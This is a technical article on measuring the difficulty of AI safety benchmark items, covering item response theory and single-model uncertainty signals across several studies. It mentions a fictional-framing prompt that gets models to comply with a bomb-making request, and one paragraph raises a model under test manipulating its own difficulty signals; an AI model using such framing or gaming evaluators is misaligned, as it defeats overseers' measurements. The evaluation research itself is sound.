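# Estimating the difficulty of alignment test items and training examples: item response theory and model uncertainty

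## What item difficulty means and how it is estimated

Item difficulty measures how hard a test question is for those who take the test. In AI alignment research, the test takers are language models. An item is one test prompt or training example, and a grader scores the model's response to it as a pass or a fail. Researchers estimate difficulty in two main ways. One is to fit item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, to the answers that many language models gave to the same items. The other is to use the uncertainty in a single language model's outputs as a stand-in for difficulty.

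A hypothetical safety benchmark has two prompts that ask for instructions for building a pipe bomb, and it rewards models for refusing. One prompt asks directly, and the other asks for the instructions as the missing page of a thriller. In this example, 98 of 100 language models refuse the direct request and 55 refuse the thriller prompt. An ordinary benchmark score gives one point for each refusal, whichever prompt it came from.

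The bare request costs as much to run as the thriller prompt but gives an evaluator almost no help in telling a safer model from a less safe one. A benchmark made up largely of bare requests saturates, meaning that nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Differences in difficulty also make scores from different benchmarks hard to compare, since the same model could score 95% on an easy set and 70% on a hard one. Difficulty matters in training too, because a model that already refuses the bare request has little left to learn from it, and an example on which every attempt fails may offer no good behaviour to reinforce. An example can also look hard only because its label is wrong, and training on it can harm the model.

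Difficulty on a safety test differs somewhat from everyday difficulty, because refusing takes no skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) scored 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and counted the response each benchmark rewards as a pass. That response is a refusal for most harmful requests, an answer for OR-Bench-Hard (a set of harmless prompts that look harmful), and a truthful answer for TruthfulQA. "Ability" here therefore means a tendency to give the rewarded response, so a model that refuses everything would have high ability on a benchmark of harmful requests and very low ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

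In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) coded correct answers as unsafe on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon. A question that is easy in the everyday sense, because nearly every model answers it correctly, is therefore among the most difficult items on their safety scale.

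### Difficult for whom

To call an item hard leaves open who finds it hard, and the number changes with the answer.

An item's difficulty for one model is the probability that the model fails it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse the thriller prompt on seven attempts out of ten and comply on the other three, which gives a pass rate of 0.7. A person can't be retested in the same way, as the online textbook chapter *Models* explains, because they remember the question, learn from it or get tired. The examiner therefore sees one answer and has to infer the probability from it. A language model that keeps no memory between calls can take the same item as often as the budget allows. The standard error of the estimated pass rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so for a pass rate of 0.7 it is about 0.14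 after ten attempts and about 0.05 after a hundred. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response per model and item, with the randomness setting at zero. This takes fewer calls but doesn't show how close each model was to the opposite result.

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty for a set of models is population difficulty, the share of the set that fails the item. In the invented example, it is 0.02 for the bare request and 0.45 for the thriller prompt. This share depends on which models are in the set. If an evaluator replaced half of the 100 models with small and old ones, the same thriller prompt would probably have a higher difficulty. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, note that human populations have a known demographic structure, while a "population" of AI models is whatever researchers chose to evaluate, and that model abilities can change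 dramatically with each release. IRT does not remove the dependence on the set of models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their fitted item parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and are not intrinsic properties of the items.

An item's difficulty for people can also differ from its difficulty for models. Most adults would immediately recognize the purpose of the thriller prompt, even though 45 of the 100 models in the example comply with it. A long exact calculation may be hard for people but easy for models. On many safety items, the hard part for a person is judging the response, such as deciding whether an answer about drug doses helps a patient or an abuser. Human difficulty ratings can be useful, but they may not match the failures of one model or of many.

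### The four logistic models

The word "model" has two uses here. Below, "IRT model" always means a statistical formula, and "model" alone means a language model.

IRT puts language models and items on the same line. A language model's position on the line is its ability, θ (theta), and an item's position is its difficulty, b. The chance of a pass depends on the distance between them, θ − b, which the logistic function converts into a probability:

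σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and z is the function's input. The result is 0.5 when z is zero, and it approaches 1 for large positive z and 0 for large negative z. The four standard IRT models differ in how many properties each item can have.

| IRT model | Chance of passing the item | Parameters of each item |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | difficulty b |
| 2PL | σ(a(θ − b)) | difficulty b, discrimination a |
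| 3PL | c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | difficulty b, discrimination a, floor c |
| 4PL | c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | difficulty b, discrimination a, floor c, ceiling d |

In the 1PL, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. Under this formula, an invented prompt that a model at θ = 0 passes 98% of the time has a difficulty of about −3.9, and one that it passes 55% of the time has a difficulty of about −0.2.

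The 2PL adds a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Suppose two items are equally difficult, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.4. A model one unit above that difficulty passes the first item 88% of the time, and a model one unit below passes it 12% of the time. For the second item, the figures are 60% and 40%. A pass on the first item is therefore much stronger evidence of higher ability than a pass on the second.

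The floor, c, accounts for test takers who pass without the ability being tested. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so c would be near 0.25. Models can't guess among options on an open-ended safety prompt, but a lenient judge can have a similar effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest this as a plausible reason why the 3PL fitted HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, somewhat better than the 2PL by one of their criteria. The ceiling, d, allows for items that even the most able models sometimes fail, and it helps in finding mislabelled items in reward-model benchmarks. Once an item has a floor or a ceiling, a model whose ability equals b no longer has a 50% chance of passing. With c = 0.25 and d = 1, it passes 62.5% of the time.

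Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the one-parameter model in 1960 in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. The formula had appeared earlier in other contexts, according to Truong and Koyejo. Rasch added the requirement that a comparison between two people should come out the same whichever items they took. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) credit the 2PL to Frederic Lord's work of 1952 and Allan Birnbaum's of 1968. Lord used the normal curve, and Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and simpler algebra.

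Psychometricians still disagree about whether the formula should include discrimination. Followers of Rasch regard the one-parameter model as a standard that a test must meet, and they would remove items whose discrimination differs from the rest because they think such items measure something else. Their opponents want the formula to fit the data, and say that removing items loses information.

The quarrel rests on a technical point about units, which *Models* explains. Under the Rasch model, a one-unit advantage in ability multiplies a model's odds of passing by 2.7 on every item. Under the 2PL, the factor depends on the item and would be 7.4 for the sharp item above and 1.5 for the blunt one, so the unit of ability is set by convention instead of by the data. This matters for claims such as "the gap between these two models is twice the gap between those two", but it matters little for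 ranking models or choosing items. Researchers working on language models have largely preferred the 2PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations within each of their benchmarks differed by roughly a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they are all equal.

### Fitting the parameters

Researchers can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they infer them from a table with one row per language model and one column per item. Each cell is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. The models in the table are the calibration cohort, and their answers determine the item parameters.

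Before fitting, researchers drop items that every model passes or every model fails. If every model passes an item, a difficulty of −5 fits the answers well, −10 fits them better, and the estimate keeps falling without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, which reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067. Discrimination estimates can also grow without limit. When every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper. To address this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a mild prior assumption about plausible values, which pulls extreme estimates back.

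The next step is to fix the scale. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so the zero point can't be determined from the answers. In the 2PL the unit is also arbitrary, since doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations changes no probability. The usual convention is to give abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the cohort. A difficulty of 0.5 then means that a model half a standard deviation above the cohort's average has a 50% chance of passing the item. The same item would have a different difficulty in a stronger cohort.

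The next step is to estimate the item parameters and abilities together, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed table most probable. For the Rasch model, the procedure can start with every ability and difficulty at zero, so that the predicted chance of a pass is 0.5 in every cell. A model that passed 70 of 100 items did better than the 50 passes predicted, so its ability goes up. An item that 98 of 100 models passed has 48 more passes than predicted, so its difficulty goes down. The procedure then recomputes the predictions and adjusts the values again, until the expected number of passes matches the observed number for every model and every item. In the 2PL, it also adjusts each item's discrimination, which rises when the item separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than the current curve predicts.

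This version estimates each ability as a separate unknown, which can bias the item estimates. Truong and Koyejo explain that when the number of items stays fixed, adding test takers does not bring these estimates to their true values, because each new test taker adds another unknown ability. They judge the bias small for benchmarks with more than about a hundred items. The common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, treats abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over the abilities a model might have, weighting each by how well it fits the model's answers. It works for all four IRT models. A third method, conditional maximum likelihood, removes abilities from the equations but works only for Rasch.

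Once the item parameters a and b have been estimated, an evaluator can estimate θ for a new model without refitting them. The evaluator runs the model on some or all of the items and, holding a and b fixed, finds the θ that best fits its passes and fails. This usually includes a prior that keeps the estimate from being extreme when the model has answered only a few items.

These estimates assume that a single trait drives the answers in the table. They also assume local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are known, the result on one item carries no further information about the result on another. Ten prompts written from the same template can easily violate local independence. If a model recognizes what the template is testing in one prompt, it will probably do so in all ten, and the fit will then treat the results as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

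### How much one answer tells

Difficulty and discrimination together determine how much an evaluator learns about a model from its answer to an item. Suppose the current estimates give the model a chance P of passing. Under the 2PL, a pass pushes the ability estimate up in proportion to a(1 − P), and a fail pushes it down in proportion to aP. If P is close to 1, a pass was expected and hardly moves the estimate. A fail would move it a good deal, but almost never happens. Average the square of these pushes over the two outcomes, and the result is the item's Fisher information at ability θ:

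I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, which happens when θ equals b. An item's information is therefore at most a²/4, as Hofmann and colleagues note.

For an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 0.5 has P = 0.5, and the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. For a much more capable model at θ = 3, the exponent is 2 × 2.5 = 5, P is 0.993, and the information is 4 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.03. An evaluator would need about 38 such items to measure the more capable model as precisely as one item measures the model at θ = 0.5.

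An item with a = 0.4 yields information of at most 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. It takes 25 such items to match the peak information of one item with a = 2, because discrimination is squared in the formula. But the item with a = 2 provides most of its information over a narrower range of θ. If both items have a difficulty of 0.5, then at θ = 3 the item with a = 0.4 yields about 0.03, slightly more than the item with a = 2.

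Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items with information of 1.0 each give a standard error of about 0.2 units on the ability scale. Reaching the same precision with low-discrimination items would take 625 of them, even if each provided its maximum information of 0.04.

Suppose for simplicity that both prompts from the beginning have a = 1, and that a model refuses the bare request 98% of the time and the thriller prompt 55% of the time. The bare request then has an information of about 0.02 and the thriller prompt about 0.25, so one thriller prompt gives as much information as about thirteen bare requests. For a very weak model, the bare request would be more informative. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model whose ability rises steadily during training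 and tracked the information of items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Because the most informative items change with ability, adaptive testing chooses each next item according to the current estimate of ability.

### When a pass rate is enough

An evaluator with a full table of answers can rank the items by the share of models that passed them and get the same order as the Rasch model gives. The fitting procedure above sets each item's difficulty so that the expected number of passes equals the observed number. The same models answer every item, and the expected number of passes falls as difficulty rises, so an item with more passes gets a lower difficulty, and items with equal pass rates get equal difficulties. The Rasch model only stretches the spacing between items, most of all near the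 ends. For a model at θ = 0, pass rates of 98% and 99.8% look similar but correspond to difficulties more than two units apart.

Likewise, under Rasch, the number of items a language model passed contains all the information in the table about its ability, regardless of which items they were. Under the 2PL, it matters which items the model passed, because the relevant score is the sum of their discriminations. A model that passes only the item with a = 2 scores 2, while one that passes only the item with a = 0.4 scores 0.4.

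IRT can correct for differences in which models took each item when some responses are missing. Suppose that ten models at θ = −1 took one item, ten models at θ = 1 took another, and half of each group passed. Both items have a pass rate of 50%, but their fitted difficulties are −1 and 1. If all twenty models had taken both items, the Rasch model would predict pass rates of about 69% and 31%. This correction requires other items that both groups answered, to put the groups on a common scale. Missing responses are common in practice because commercial models get withdrawn, judges fail to return a score and budgets run out.

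Varying discrimination can also make pass rates rank items differently from b. In a cohort split equally among abilities of −1, 0 and 1, an item with a = 2 and b = 0.8 would have a pass rate of 26%. An item with a = 0.4 and b = 1.2 would have a pass rate of 39% despite its higher difficulty, because its flatter curve gives weak models a better chance of passing. Both rankings are valid, since the pass rate measures how this cohort performed and b is the ability at which a model has even odds of passing. A trainer who wants to know how often models of a certain kind fail may care more about the pass rate.

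IRT also puts each model's θ and each item's b on the same scale, so the formula gives the probability that any model passes any item, including pairs that nobody has run. A population difficulty of 0.45 doesn't show which models fail the thriller prompt, or whether a model that passed most of the other items will pass this one.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested such predictions on medical exam questions. They estimated item parameters from 57 language models, used 80% of the items to place each additional model on the scale, and predicted its answers to the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, but this figure is hard to judge because they give no simple baseline, such as predicting that a model will do whatever most of the 57 models did on the same question.

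The same study shows that fitted difficulty can closely track plain error rate in real data. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL for each of 11 medical topics, using responses from 71 language models. In every topic, the correlation between a question's fitted b and the share of models that got it wrong was between 0.96 and 0.98. The error rate would have sorted these questions from easy to hard nearly as well as the IRT fit, without fitting a model.

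Two features of the study probably increased the agreement between b and error rate. First, before the main calibration, Luo and colleagues removed questions that aligned poorly with the main trait of their topic, leaving 645 of 1,100. Such questions tend to have low discrimination, which is where b and error rate are most likely to differ. Second, the exam was far from saturated, with overall accuracies from about 15% to 75%. On a safety benchmark where nearly every model passes nearly every item, one or two failures determine an item's position on either measure, so both become unreliable.

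Using IRT affected the estimates of the language models' abilities more than the estimates of question difficulty. Among models with equal accuracy on a topic, estimated abilities differed by up to two units, depending on which questions each had answered correctly. So a high correlation for difficulty does not show that IRT was superfluous in this study.

### Signals from a single model

Population difficulty and IRT both require graded answers from many models. A trainer often has only one model, and sometimes has no reliable grader for the prompts. The pass rate over repeated attempts can be measured with one model, but it still requires a grader. A self-uncertainty signal can be computed from that model's outputs alone, without a grader.

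*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares several such signals with population difficulty. Perturbation inconsistency is how much the model's answer changes when someone alters the prompt slightly without changing its meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning, so two wordings of the same answer count as one. Token-level uncertainty reflects how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which are words or word pieces. Solution length is how much the model writes. Another common signal is stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is.

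These quantities measure the model's uncertainty, which is not the same as the item's difficulty. Each could be high for reasons unrelated to the item, such as a habit of long answers, and low on an item that the model confidently gets wrong. For example, a model that complies with the thriller prompt on every attempt, in much the same words, shows almost no uncertainty.

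## One model's confidence compared with the failures of other models

A trainer who has one model and no grader can use that model's uncertainty as a measure of difficulty only if uncertainty correlates with failure. Bao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where known answers make failures easy to count. They had eight language models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answer 500 multiple-choice problems from HARP and 500 problems from E2H-AMC, which draws on the American Mathematics Competitions for secondary school students.

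The researchers then compared each model's uncertainty on a problem with the share of the other seven models that failed it. They excluded the model's own result because it would otherwise have counted towards the failure rate that its uncertainty was supposed to predict.

This target is a population difficulty computed from seven models, not a fitted IRT difficulty. It can take only eight values from 0 to 1, and it counts a failure by the strongest model the same as a failure by the weakest.

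### How the signals work

Bao and colleagues measured perturbation inconsistency by having a model reword each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, such as changing the order of the premises, turning the text into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. The tested model then answered all seven versions. Perturbation inconsistency is the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers in which the two answers disagree.

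In one HARP problem about a complex number, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer, E, to the original wording. On the seven rewordings it answered E twice and A three times, and the software could not extract an answer from the other two responses. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so 4 of the 21 pairs of responses agree and the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight models failed this problem, so the high inconsistency correctly marked it as hard even though Qwen3-8B had answered the original wording correctly.

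A missing answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer, including another missing one. This stops a model from looking consistent by repeatedly failing to answer, but formatting problems then raise the inconsistency score. Without the two missing answers, 4 of 10 pairs would agree and the score would be 0.60.

Semantic entropy uses seven answers to the unchanged problem, sampled with some randomness. Another model call groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is 0 if all seven agree, 0.68 if they split four to three, and 1.95 if all seven differ.

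Mean token entropy applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for the next token and averages the result over the response. Every token has equal weight, so uncertainty between "so" and "thus" adds as much as the same uncertainty between two numerical results.

Bao and colleagues also collected three self-reports from the model. They asked it to rate the problem's difficulty for a strong AI model from 1 to 5, to give its chance of answering correctly from 0 to 100, or to choose one of five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure".

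### How well they track other models' failures

The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each signal and the failures of the other models. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Signal | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, answered correctly | E2H-AMC, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
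| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.47 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Stated chance of error | 0.39 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Verbal uncertainty label | 0.29 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.55 is high enough to separate a generally harder group of problems from a generally easier one, but individual problems will often be misplaced. The averages also cover different numbers of models: eight for solution length and token entropy, four for inconsistency and semantic entropy, and four or five for the self-reports. Small gaps between rows therefore mean little. Solution length did about as well as the two signals that need many extra calls, although it can be measured from a single answer.

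The two right-hand columns cover only problems that the model being examined answered correctly. Most of the correlation remains there, so the signals do more than detect the model's own mistakes. When the model's answer is correct but unstable, other models often fail the problem.

On problems that the model got wrong, the correlations were much lower, at 0.18 for inconsistency, 0.14 for semantic entropy and 0.21 for length. Part of the drop is probably because problems that one model fails tend to be hard for the others too, so their difficulty varies less. Even so, the signals were weakest on the failures, which safety evaluators most want to find.

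The difficulty ranking used as the target also varied with the choice of models. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.52 on HARP and 0.85 on E2H-AMC. Across all 35 possible splits, the median correlations were 0.46 and 0.82. On HARP, the failures of four models correlated with those of the other four about as strongly as one model's inconsistency correlated with the failures of seven. Some of the signals' shortfall probably comes from having so few reference models.

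Outside mathematics, the researchers tested three models each on reading comprehension, logical deduction and a mixture of academic subjects. The correlation for inconsistency was positive in all nine combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.24 to 0.48, while the correlation for token entropy was negative in some. These figures are rougher than the ones for mathematics because the target for each model was based on only two others.

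Bao and colleagues also used inconsistency to decide which problems to pass from a weak model to a stronger one. They passed on problems with intermediate inconsistency, because the stronger model often failed the hardest problems as well. This beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points. In three of the four comparisons, the best alternative was choosing problems at random. On 280 test items, a gain of 0.3 points is about one item.

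### Difficulty for students

Exam boards want to know how hard a question is before any student has taken it. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2025), in *Are You Doubtful?*, tried to predict difficulty from the uncertainty of nine open models. They used questions from a first-year biopsychology course, the US medical licensing exam and Cambridge English reading tests. Each model answered every question with its options in up to ten orders. The researchers recorded the average probability that the model gave to the correct option and the share of orders in which it chose that option. They then trained a regression to predict students' results from these figures.

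Using model uncertainty to predict question difficulty reduced the error by 12% on biopsychology, 2% on the medical exam and 4% on the reading tests, compared with predicting the average difficulty for every question. Adding features of the question's text increased the reductions to 18%, 8% and 10%.

The reading tests also had Rasch difficulties fitted to students' answers. Model uncertainty alone reduced the error in predicting these difficulties by 4%, text alone by 8%, and the two together by about 15%. This directly compares model uncertainty with fitted IRT difficulty, but the difficulties reflect people's answers rather than models'.

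Both uncertainty measures depend on the answer key. If a model puts 99% of its probability on a wrong option, the correct option gets almost none, and the regression can treat the question as hard. The measures are therefore closer to a graded pass rate than to the signals that Bao and colleagues computed without a key. Zotos and colleagues point out that the method stops working when models become good enough to answer every question with full confidence.

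How hard a question is for language models can differ greatly from how hard it is for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams. The correlation between the fitted difficulties and the difficulties for students was 0.13 on the US medical exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other three. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each answered correctly by over 90% of the models.

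Bao and colleagues found somewhat closer agreement between the failure rates of their eight models and human difficulty labels, with correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) explains that the E2H-AMC labels are IRT difficulties fitted to the results of students who sat the competition.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to rate how difficult each question was. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for students and were nearly useless for predicting the model's own errors. AUROC, the usual measure of such predictions, is the chance that a question the model got wrong has a higher difficulty rating than one it got right, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.56, and the best, GPT-5, reached 0.67. This suggests that asking a model how hard a question is won't reveal which questions it gets wrong.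 It isn't a fair test of stated confidence, however, because the models could see the correct answer while rating, and the prompt asked about difficulty in general instead of their own chance of error.

Ratings are also less useful when a user needs difficulty values and not just a ranking. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compared ten models' ratings with IRT difficulties from Brazil's national secondary school exam. The models ranked questions usefully, but their values were systematically off in both level and spread.

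A model's internal activations may hold more information about difficulty than its ratings show. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), a linear formula trained on activations predicted how difficult E2H-AMC problems are for humans, with a correlation of 0.88. For a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty labels came from other language models, the correlation was 0.58. The two results come from different problems, so the gap may not be due to the difference between human and model difficulty. The method needs difficulty labels for training, which a trainer with one model and no grader doesn't have.

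### Difficulty for this model in particular

An item may be hard for one model partly for reasons that don't make it hard for others. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a record for each of four models, listing its past tasks, its stated confidence on each and whether it succeeded. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar entries, counting stated confidence as part of the similarity, and calculates the model's success rate on them. It then shows the model its record, asks for a revised confidence and averages that with the success rate.

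Such a record might only show which tasks are hard for every model. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared a model's successes with its failures only among tasks that the same number of the other three models had solved. Averaged over nine benchmarks, their estimate ranked a success above a failure 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the model's initial stated confidence. When they gave a model another model's record of the same tasks, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. They conclude that models' records share information about which problems are hard, but that a model's own record also reflects its particular pattern of failure.

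The control for shared difficulty is coarse, because three models give only four levels and tasks within a level may still differ in difficulty. Borrowing another model's record also made results only slightly worse, which suggests that the models share much of the useful information. Still, these results give a trainer some reason to measure difficulty on the model in training instead of relying only on other models' failures.

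### Confident and unsafe

A mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that can't solve it will often give different wrong answers on different attempts. But if the only possible outcomes for a harmful prompt are refusal and compliance, there is only one way to fail. The table shows how this affects disagreement between attempts in a hypothetical case where attempts are independent and errors on a five-option question are spread evenly over the four wrong options.

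| Chance of passing | Pairs that disagree, five-option question | Pairs that disagree, refuse-or-comply prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 32% |
| 0% | 75% | 0% |

On the five-option question, disagreement generally rises as the model gets worse. On the harmful prompt, it rises and then falls back to zero, so a model that always complies shows the same disagreement as one that always refuses. An evaluator who used disagreement to measure difficulty would rank the prompts that most reliably produce unsafe behaviour among the easiest.

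When each response either passes or fails, the share of disagreeing pairs is 2P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a pass. This is proportional to the item's Fisher information when discrimination is fixed. Disagreement can therefore help find prompts that a model is about equally likely to pass or fail, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Comparing the full text of the responses would not solve this, because two equally unsafe responses can differ in content, and so can two refusals.

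Models also fail consistently on factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but from repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.36–0.54, about chance. This drop follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected repeated errors for their agreement. But they didn't use token probability in the selection, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

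Across nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about the same number of repeated errors, or slightly more.

The failures of other models would not necessarily expose these errors either, because a question that one model gets wrong and most others get right has a low population difficulty. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a detector on the activations of both models. It found repeated errors better than a detector that used only the first model's activations.

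The evidence from harmful prompts is more favourable to uncertainty signals than the table might suggest. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 responses per prompt at varying levels of randomness. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and stability was the share of responses with the most common label. Within each model, prompts with more full compliance had lower stability, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, so uncertainty helped identify the prompts more likely to produce unsafe answers.

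The four models refused 79% to 93% of the time, which probably explains the result. Most prompts were near the top of the table, where a little more compliance increases disagreement. Copyright requests had a compliance rate of 46% and a stability of only 0.57, while self-harm prompts had a stability of 0.99. If a model usually complied, most of its prompts would be near the bottom of the table, where more compliance reduces disagreement.

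Stability is also weak evidence of which model is safer. In Larsen's comparison, Gemma 3 12B was the most stable model and had the lowest refusal rate, while Qwen3-8B refused most often and was one of the two least stable. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and many of Gemma's responses that weren't refusals complied only partially.

A model's grading of its own answers is also not a reliable substitute for true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true outcomes in a model's record with the majority vote among its own answers. On tasks where the majority was wrong, this raised the estimated confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 compared with a correctly graded record. A separate judge model that agreed with the true outcome 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit of correct grading. For an evaluator looking for confident unsafe behaviour, an imperfect independent judge may therefore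 be more useful than a precise measure of the model's own uncertainty.

A model under test can also influence these signals, because they all come from its own outputs, but it has no such influence over how other models respond to the same item. Stated confidence is the easiest to influence, since a model could call any prompt easy. Length and consistency can change too, even without any intent to deceive. For example, training that rewards short answers would shorten solutions without making the problems easier. None of these studies tested whether a model would deliberately manipulate its signals.

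The advantages of self-uncertainty signals are mainly practical. They need no calibration cohort, and solution length needs no extra model calls. Measuring inconsistency takes more work, since every item requires seven rewordings, checks that their meaning is unchanged, and seven more answers, but it still involves only one model under test. Self-uncertainty signals may also be more suitable when a trainer wants to know which items are hard for a particular model, which is why some methods for choosing preference pairs or ordering reinforcement learning examples use that model's own signals. If a grader is available, though, the pass rate over repeated attempts measures this more directly. A harmful prompt with which the model always complies would have a pass rate of zero, correctly marking it as hard for that model.

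No published study appears to have compared self-uncertainty signals with fitted IRT difficulty on safety items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response from each model per item, so their data can't be used to measure how much a model's responses vary between attempts. A researcher could test the relationship by repeatedly sampling a few of the same models on items whose difficulties are already known. If the 2PL describes refusals well, a model's responses should disagree most on items whose difficulty is close to its ability, and less on easier or harder ones.

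## Item response theory fitted to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks

The IRT study of safety benchmarks with the most language models so far is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of eight benchmarks. They explain in a forum post that they ran the models themselves to get a complete table of answers, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues reused existing results.

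### What counts as a pass

| Benchmark | Response that passes | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Text matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model trained for the task | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request written in an unusual style | Language model | 676 |
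| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Responding safely to a health request | Text matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score | 817 |

The counts leave out the items dropped before fitting, so they add up to 5,067 and not to the original 5,255.

Each benchmark came with its own judge, so an item's fitted difficulty partly reflects how that judge scores responses. Some judges are also much less stable. When the researchers collected answers again from some of the models, a typical model's result changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA judge compares the answer with reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. This noise makes items look less discriminating than they would with a steadier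 judge.

Scoring every response as a pass or a fail also loses information. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond helpfully without refusing or giving the harmful content.

Of the 192 models, 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks, and 134 of those also had a valid judge score for every item. The analysis of underlying traits used only these 134. The 192 models are far from a random sample. Thirty-six are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the newest Anthropic models included are from the 4.5 generation, so the fitted difficulties may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

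### Keeping discrimination estimates under control

Suppose the five least safe of 170 models fail an item and the other 165 pass it. The fifth least safe model has an ability of −2.1 and the sixth has −1.9, so the best estimate of the item's difficulty is about −2.0. With a discrimination of 10, the 2PL gives each of these two models a 73% chance of its observed result. A discrimination of 50 raises that chance to 99.3%, and higher values raise it further, so the estimated discrimination of such an item can grow without limit.

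A perfect split like this can easily happen by chance when only a few models fail an item. Human tests often have thousands of test takers, which makes chance splits rare, but here each benchmark had fewer than 200 models and up to 1,318 items. The problem is worse for an evaluator who shortens a test by keeping the items with the highest discrimination, because many of those items will have split the models by chance.

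Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by adding two priors, which make very high discriminations and extreme values of the item's intercept unlikely. The intercept is −ab, the part of a(θ − b) that doesn't depend on the model.

To check whether the priors helped, they split the models randomly into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first fit and measured how much of that discrimination the same items had in the second. The table gives averages over ten splits.

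| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

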